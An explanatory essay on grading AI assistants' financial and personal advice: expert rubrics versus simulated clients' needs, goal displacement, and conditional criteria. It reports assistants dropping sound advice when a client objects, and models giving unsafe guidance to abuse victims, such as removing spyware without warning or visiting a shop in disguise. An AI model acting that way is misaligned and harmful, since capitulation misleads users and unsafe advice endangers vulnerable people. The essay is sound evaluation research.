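*PersonaChatBench* grades the same financial advice in two ways. The first uses the experts' rubric, with its pass mark of half the points. The second uses the simulated client's private list of two or three needs. For example, a careful learner needs plain language that keeps the substance, and a concise pragmatist needs a focused reply that keeps the essential caveats. To pass the second, the assistant must fully meet every need marked as critical. A need counts only if the client has expressed it and the assistant has had a chance to respond.

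The two rankings of the 18 assistants in the main comparison were essentially unrelated, with a correlation of 0.13. The table shows four of these assistants. Its last column is the product of the first two, which is the share that would pass both grades if the grades were independent.

| Assistant | Passes the rubric | Meets critical needs | Passes both | Both, if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
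| Fable 5.1 | 67.9% | 25.2% | 16.8% | 17.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.9% | 62.9% | 32.9% | 33.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 39.3% | 12.9% | 3.9% | 5.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21.6% | 63.0% | 13.4% | 13.6% |

The last two columns nearly match, so knowing that a conversation passed the rubric tells us almost nothing about whether it met the client's needs. *PersonaChatBench* reports a median failure rate on needs of 74%, both among conversations that passed the rubric and among all conversations.

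Length is part of the explanation. The median length of first replies ranged from 268 words for the briefest assistant to 749 for the longest, and assistants that wrote more earned more rubric points. Clients who wanted a short, focused answer were among the hardest to satisfy. A rubric that lists 17 things to mention encourages long answers, which a worried person may not want.

The researchers also designed the needs to be separate from the rubric. The needs mostly concern how the advice reaches the client, while the experts' criteria cover whether it is correct, so the researchers should have expected a weak link between the grades. In the main comparison, GPT-6 Luna played the client, judged the conversations and came first on needs. OpenAI models took the top six places and had the shortest conversations, so it is hard to tell favouritism from a real advantage in brevity.

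Client satisfaction is not a safe substitute for the rubric. When a contrarian client objected to advice that the rubric favoured, 70% of conversations met the client's critical needs if the assistant dropped the advice, compared with 66% if it held its position. An assistant that retreats to "it depends" can seem to be answering the objection thoughtfully.

The benchmark's travel section shows the opposite error, in which a response loses task marks for respecting the user. One client wanted to put off a choice, and GPT-6 Luna helped them do so. It met both of the client's needs but scored zero on the task because the task grade required a recorded choice. Gemini 3.7 recorded a rental car that the client had asked to keep provisional, and got full marks for the task. In the lending case, "wait a week and ask him what the money is for" may be the best advice, but it would fail a criterion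 that required a decision.

### Advice that is kind but doesn't help

A response can also give a different kind of help from what the user wants. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) use the term "goal displacement" for reassurance that replaces the help the user asked for. They wrote 230 scenarios in areas such as money, health and relationships, each with a stated goal for the user, and then scored 4,134 responses by 18 models.

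The main tool is a deletion test, in which the rater mentally removes every sentence that only comforts or encourages, then judges whether what remains is a complete reply. Suppose the lending response reads, "It's hard when family asks for help. You obviously care about him. Trust yourself and you'll make the right choice." Nothing is left after the deletions. An equally warm response that also explains the risk to the savings and drafts the message passes easily. Raters score how much comfort displaces practical help on a scale from 0 to 3, and an average of 2 or more fails.

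In 130 of the scenarios, a fact such as a missed deadline makes the obvious answer wrong, and in half of these the user is also distressed. In another 35, the user is distressed and wants only sympathy, so a response fails if it solves problems the user didn't ask it to solve.

| Model | Comfort in place of help | Unwanted problem-solving |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.0% | 22.9% |
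| GPT-4o-mini | 32.3% | 5.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 13.1% | 41.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.7% | 34.3% |

Most of the stronger models almost never made the first mistake, and all of them are old by late 2026. The second column matters more for anyone writing a rubric, because most rubrics award points for content, and a model that offers a grieving person a five-step plan would usually score higher for it. The rubric's author has to decide from the conversation whether the user wants practical help. The user in the lending example makes this clear by asking for a decision and a message, but many people don't.

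Raters can apply the deletion test fairly consistently. Two people who had not helped to design it scored 191 responses, and their weighted kappa, which counts a near miss as partial agreement, was 0.79. This isn't directly comparable with the Dutch alpha of 0.150 for tone, but it suggests that people agree more on a specific question, such as whether a complete answer remains without the comforting sentences, than on whether the tone is right. Model graders agreed less with the same two people, with a weighted kappa of 0.49.

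Ariel and Laban acknowledge that the test has limits. It checks whether a response contains substantive help, but that help could still be wrong. It also measures each response against the goal written into the scenario, while real users often have unstated goals or conflicting ones, such as protecting their savings and staying close to their brother.

### Best now or best in the long run

Even experts who compare whole responses may give different answers depending on how researchers phrase the question. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) took 50 posts from a Reddit forum on self-discipline. For each post, they collected the top-voted comment, another highly rated comment, and replies by GPT-4o and GPT-5. The 161 raters worked in jobs that involve giving advice, such as teaching, coaching and human resources. Without knowing who wrote each reply, the raters scored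 it on six statements. They then ranked the four replies twice, first by which was best overall and then by which would help the person most over the next few months.

Both AI models beat both human comments. GPT-4o and GPT-5 were about level on the first ranking. GPT-4o was slightly ahead on the second, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

A follow-up study with 49 raters and 25 of the posts compared AI-edited versions of the top human comments and of GPT-4o's replies. The reversal was clearer here. Freely edited human comments ranked first for "best overall", but freely edited GPT-4o replies ranked first for long-term benefit. The sample is small, so the exact order might change in a larger study.

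Whoever writes a rubric faces the same choice, usually without noticing. Criteria about warmth and clarity favour the reply that feels best today, while criteria about repayment terms and emergency funds favour the one that may look wise in a year.

Length could explain some of these preferences, as it did for the lawyers in JudgmentBench. The freely edited human comments averaged 317 words, while a version edited to follow experts' suggestions averaged 120 and came last on both rankings. Kumar and colleagues also stress that they measured how good the advice seemed. Nobody followed it, so the "long-term" ranking is based on strangers' predictions.

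### Criteria that suit more than one answer

The simplest remedy is to grade how a response reaches its recommendation. The criterion "Recommends not lending" could become "compares lending with at least one alternative, using what the user said about their savings". Thoughtful advice for or against lending can then earn the points.

Process criteria still depend on which considerations their author thought of. MoReBench, a 2025 benchmark of moral dilemmas, uses process criteria written by philosophers. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, found that 44% of these criteria broke the benchmark's rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting them to follow the rule raised models' scores by 18.4 points on average. Some of that rise may be because general criteria are easier to meet.

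They also had models write rubrics for the same dilemmas. Even in the 100 cases where the philosophers' rubrics seemed to contain the most unique points, the models' rubrics had over twice as many unique points as the philosophers' did. A rubric written by one author is unlikely to include every reasonable consideration.

Another problem is that process criteria reward mentioning things. Zhu and Lazar note that good moral reasoning doesn't consist of listing as many considerations as possible. In their results, a rubric written by Llama 3.1 8B, a small and dated model, covered 86% of the philosophers' points on average, compared with 84% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Covering a list evidently takes much less judgement than deciding what matters in a particular case. The rubric therefore also needs a criterion for whether the recommendation fits the reasons given.

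**Conditional criteria** apply only to some responses. If a response recommends the loan, it should explain how the user would pay for an emergency. If it recommends refusing, the message should be an actual refusal that doesn't blame the brother. The score then leaves out any criterion whose condition isn't met:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i c_i w_i z_i}{\sum_i c_i \max(w_i, 0)}$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if criterion $i$ applies to the response and 0 if it doesn't. The other symbols have their usual meanings.

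Conditional criteria solve the problem of opposite recommendations, but the two branches have to be equally demanding. Suppose 25 points apply to every response, and recommending a loan triggers two more criteria worth 5 points each. A response that recommends the loan and misses one of the extra criteria scores 30 out of 35, or 86%. An equally careful response that recommends refusing has no extra criteria to miss and scores 100%, so the rubric unintentionally makes refusing the safer recommendation.

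Conditional criteria also give assistants a reason to avoid taking a position, because a response that says "only you can decide" triggers neither branch. One unconditional criterion can prevent this by requiring the response either to make a recommendation or to state which missing fact would settle the matter. When the user has left out such a fact, a response could earn the points by writing, "If he repaid you last time, a smaller loan seems reasonable. If he didn't, I'd say no."

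### Different users, different rubrics

A team can also write several rubrics for the same conversation, one for each kind of user. For each question, *PersonaChatBench* has a model write profiles of five clients who differ in traits such as financial knowledge, initial trust and attitude to risk. A fixed rule turns any extreme trait into a need. For example, a client who knows little about finance needs plain language. The lending team might write one rubric for a user who puts family first and another for a user who puts security first. Both would have the same factual criteria but different weights. If one response scores higher under both rubrics, the result doesn't depend on which user's values the team chose.

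This makes differences between users visible, but someone still has to invent the users and decide how much each one counts. *PersonaChatBench* acknowledges that the real-life frequency of its clients is unknown. An assistant that sees only the lending user's three messages can't tell which rubric will apply, so it may deserve credit for asking. The approach also multiplies the work of writing and checking criteria.

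The 148 undergraduates surveyed by Kumar and colleagues disagreed about whether they wanted a chatbot for personal problems to be like a friend, a coach or an ordinary assistant. The friend was more popular among students who trusted AI more, and the ordinary assistant among those who trusted it less. Two or three invented users can't represent that range of preferences, though they are better than one.

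### Publishing disagreement instead of hiding it

Another remedy is to report how much experts agree on each criterion. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026) needed a similar measure in *GrowLoop* to judge whether chatbots converse like people. Their annotators were unanimous on only about half of the responses. They disagreed about style, what the user was feeling, and whether to offer advice. For example, one annotator could find a short reply cold while another found it tactful.

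The researchers therefore require the model grader to match the annotators only when the annotators agree with each other. When they disagree, any reasonable judgement is accepted, even one that no annotator chose. This avoids treating a three-to-two majority as the truth, but someone still has to decide what counts as reasonable.

Experts should judge separately whether a response meets each criterion and whether meeting it should earn points. For example, they may agree that a response recommends refusing a loan but disagree completely on whether it should earn points for that. A team could use only widely supported criteria in the main score and report the contested ones separately. It should also break the votes down by profession, because 50% support could come from every financial planner voting in favour and every family therapist voting against, rather than from disagreement within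 each profession.

Removing contested criteria altogether would go too far. Based on the Dutch results, tone might be among the first criteria removed, although it matters a great deal to the person reading the advice. Experts can also agree because they share a background, so a unanimous panel of financial planners may reflect only the views of their profession.

### Asking the person who needed the advice

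The most direct remedy is to ask the user and report their answer next to the rubric score. Only the user in the Dutch study could say that social contact was exhausting. An expert who judges the response as a whole can also catch one that meets every criterion and is still somehow awful.

Users can't reliably detect factual mistakes, though. When the developers in the Dutch study checked a sample of the system's claims about users' diaries, 21% were inconsistent with the data. Ng and colleagues note that the users' ratings and remarks gave no sign of serious errors. People may also prefer advice that agrees with them. Averaging the user's rating with the rubric score would hide both problems, so the two scores should stay separate.

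Neither grade measures what happened after the user got the advice. A team could contact users after three months and ask what they did and whether they regret it, but many won't reply, and those who do can't know how the other choice would have turned out. A randomised trial that gave people advice from different assistants would provide better evidence about the assistants, but it wouldn't show whether a particular response was good advice for the person who received it.

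### What a rubric can still catch

The strongest argument for using a rubric anyway is that much bad advice is bad regardless of the user's values. A response that ignores the savings, leaves out the message or misstates the law on spoken agreements fails the user whether or not they want to lend.

*HelpBench* tested 18 models, which averaged 82%, but 14% of all responses scored below 65%. Such a score is worse than it sounds because responses earn points for avoiding flaws. For example, a blank response to one sample question about the privacy tool Tor would earn 8 of 21 points (38%) on the factual criteria.

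Some of the weak responses left out vital information, which no reasonable difference in values would excuse. When asked about removing spyware in a case of domestic abuse, most models gave technical instructions without warning that suddenly removing it could provoke the abuser to violence. On another question, models correctly recommended copying a file into an encrypted vault but didn't mention that the original would remain on the computer.

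Other responses recommended steps out of proportion to the problem. One told a user who suspected their device had a virus that the safest course was to get rid of the device. Others guessed at people's motives. One, for example, described a divorce as contentious when the user had asked only about security. N1 in the lending rubric penalises the same kind of guess about the brother.

These are good reasons to put most of a rubric's weight, and nearly all its required criteria, on stated facts, explicit requests and serious harms. The rubric's author still has to know which harms to look for. When one user asked a model how to hide their location from an abuser, the response included advice to visit a shop in disguise, on the grounds that "abusers rarely go to stores midday." Few authors would think to write a criterion against this advice. The researchers found it among the low-scoring responses,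 but it could just as easily have appeared in one that met every criterion.
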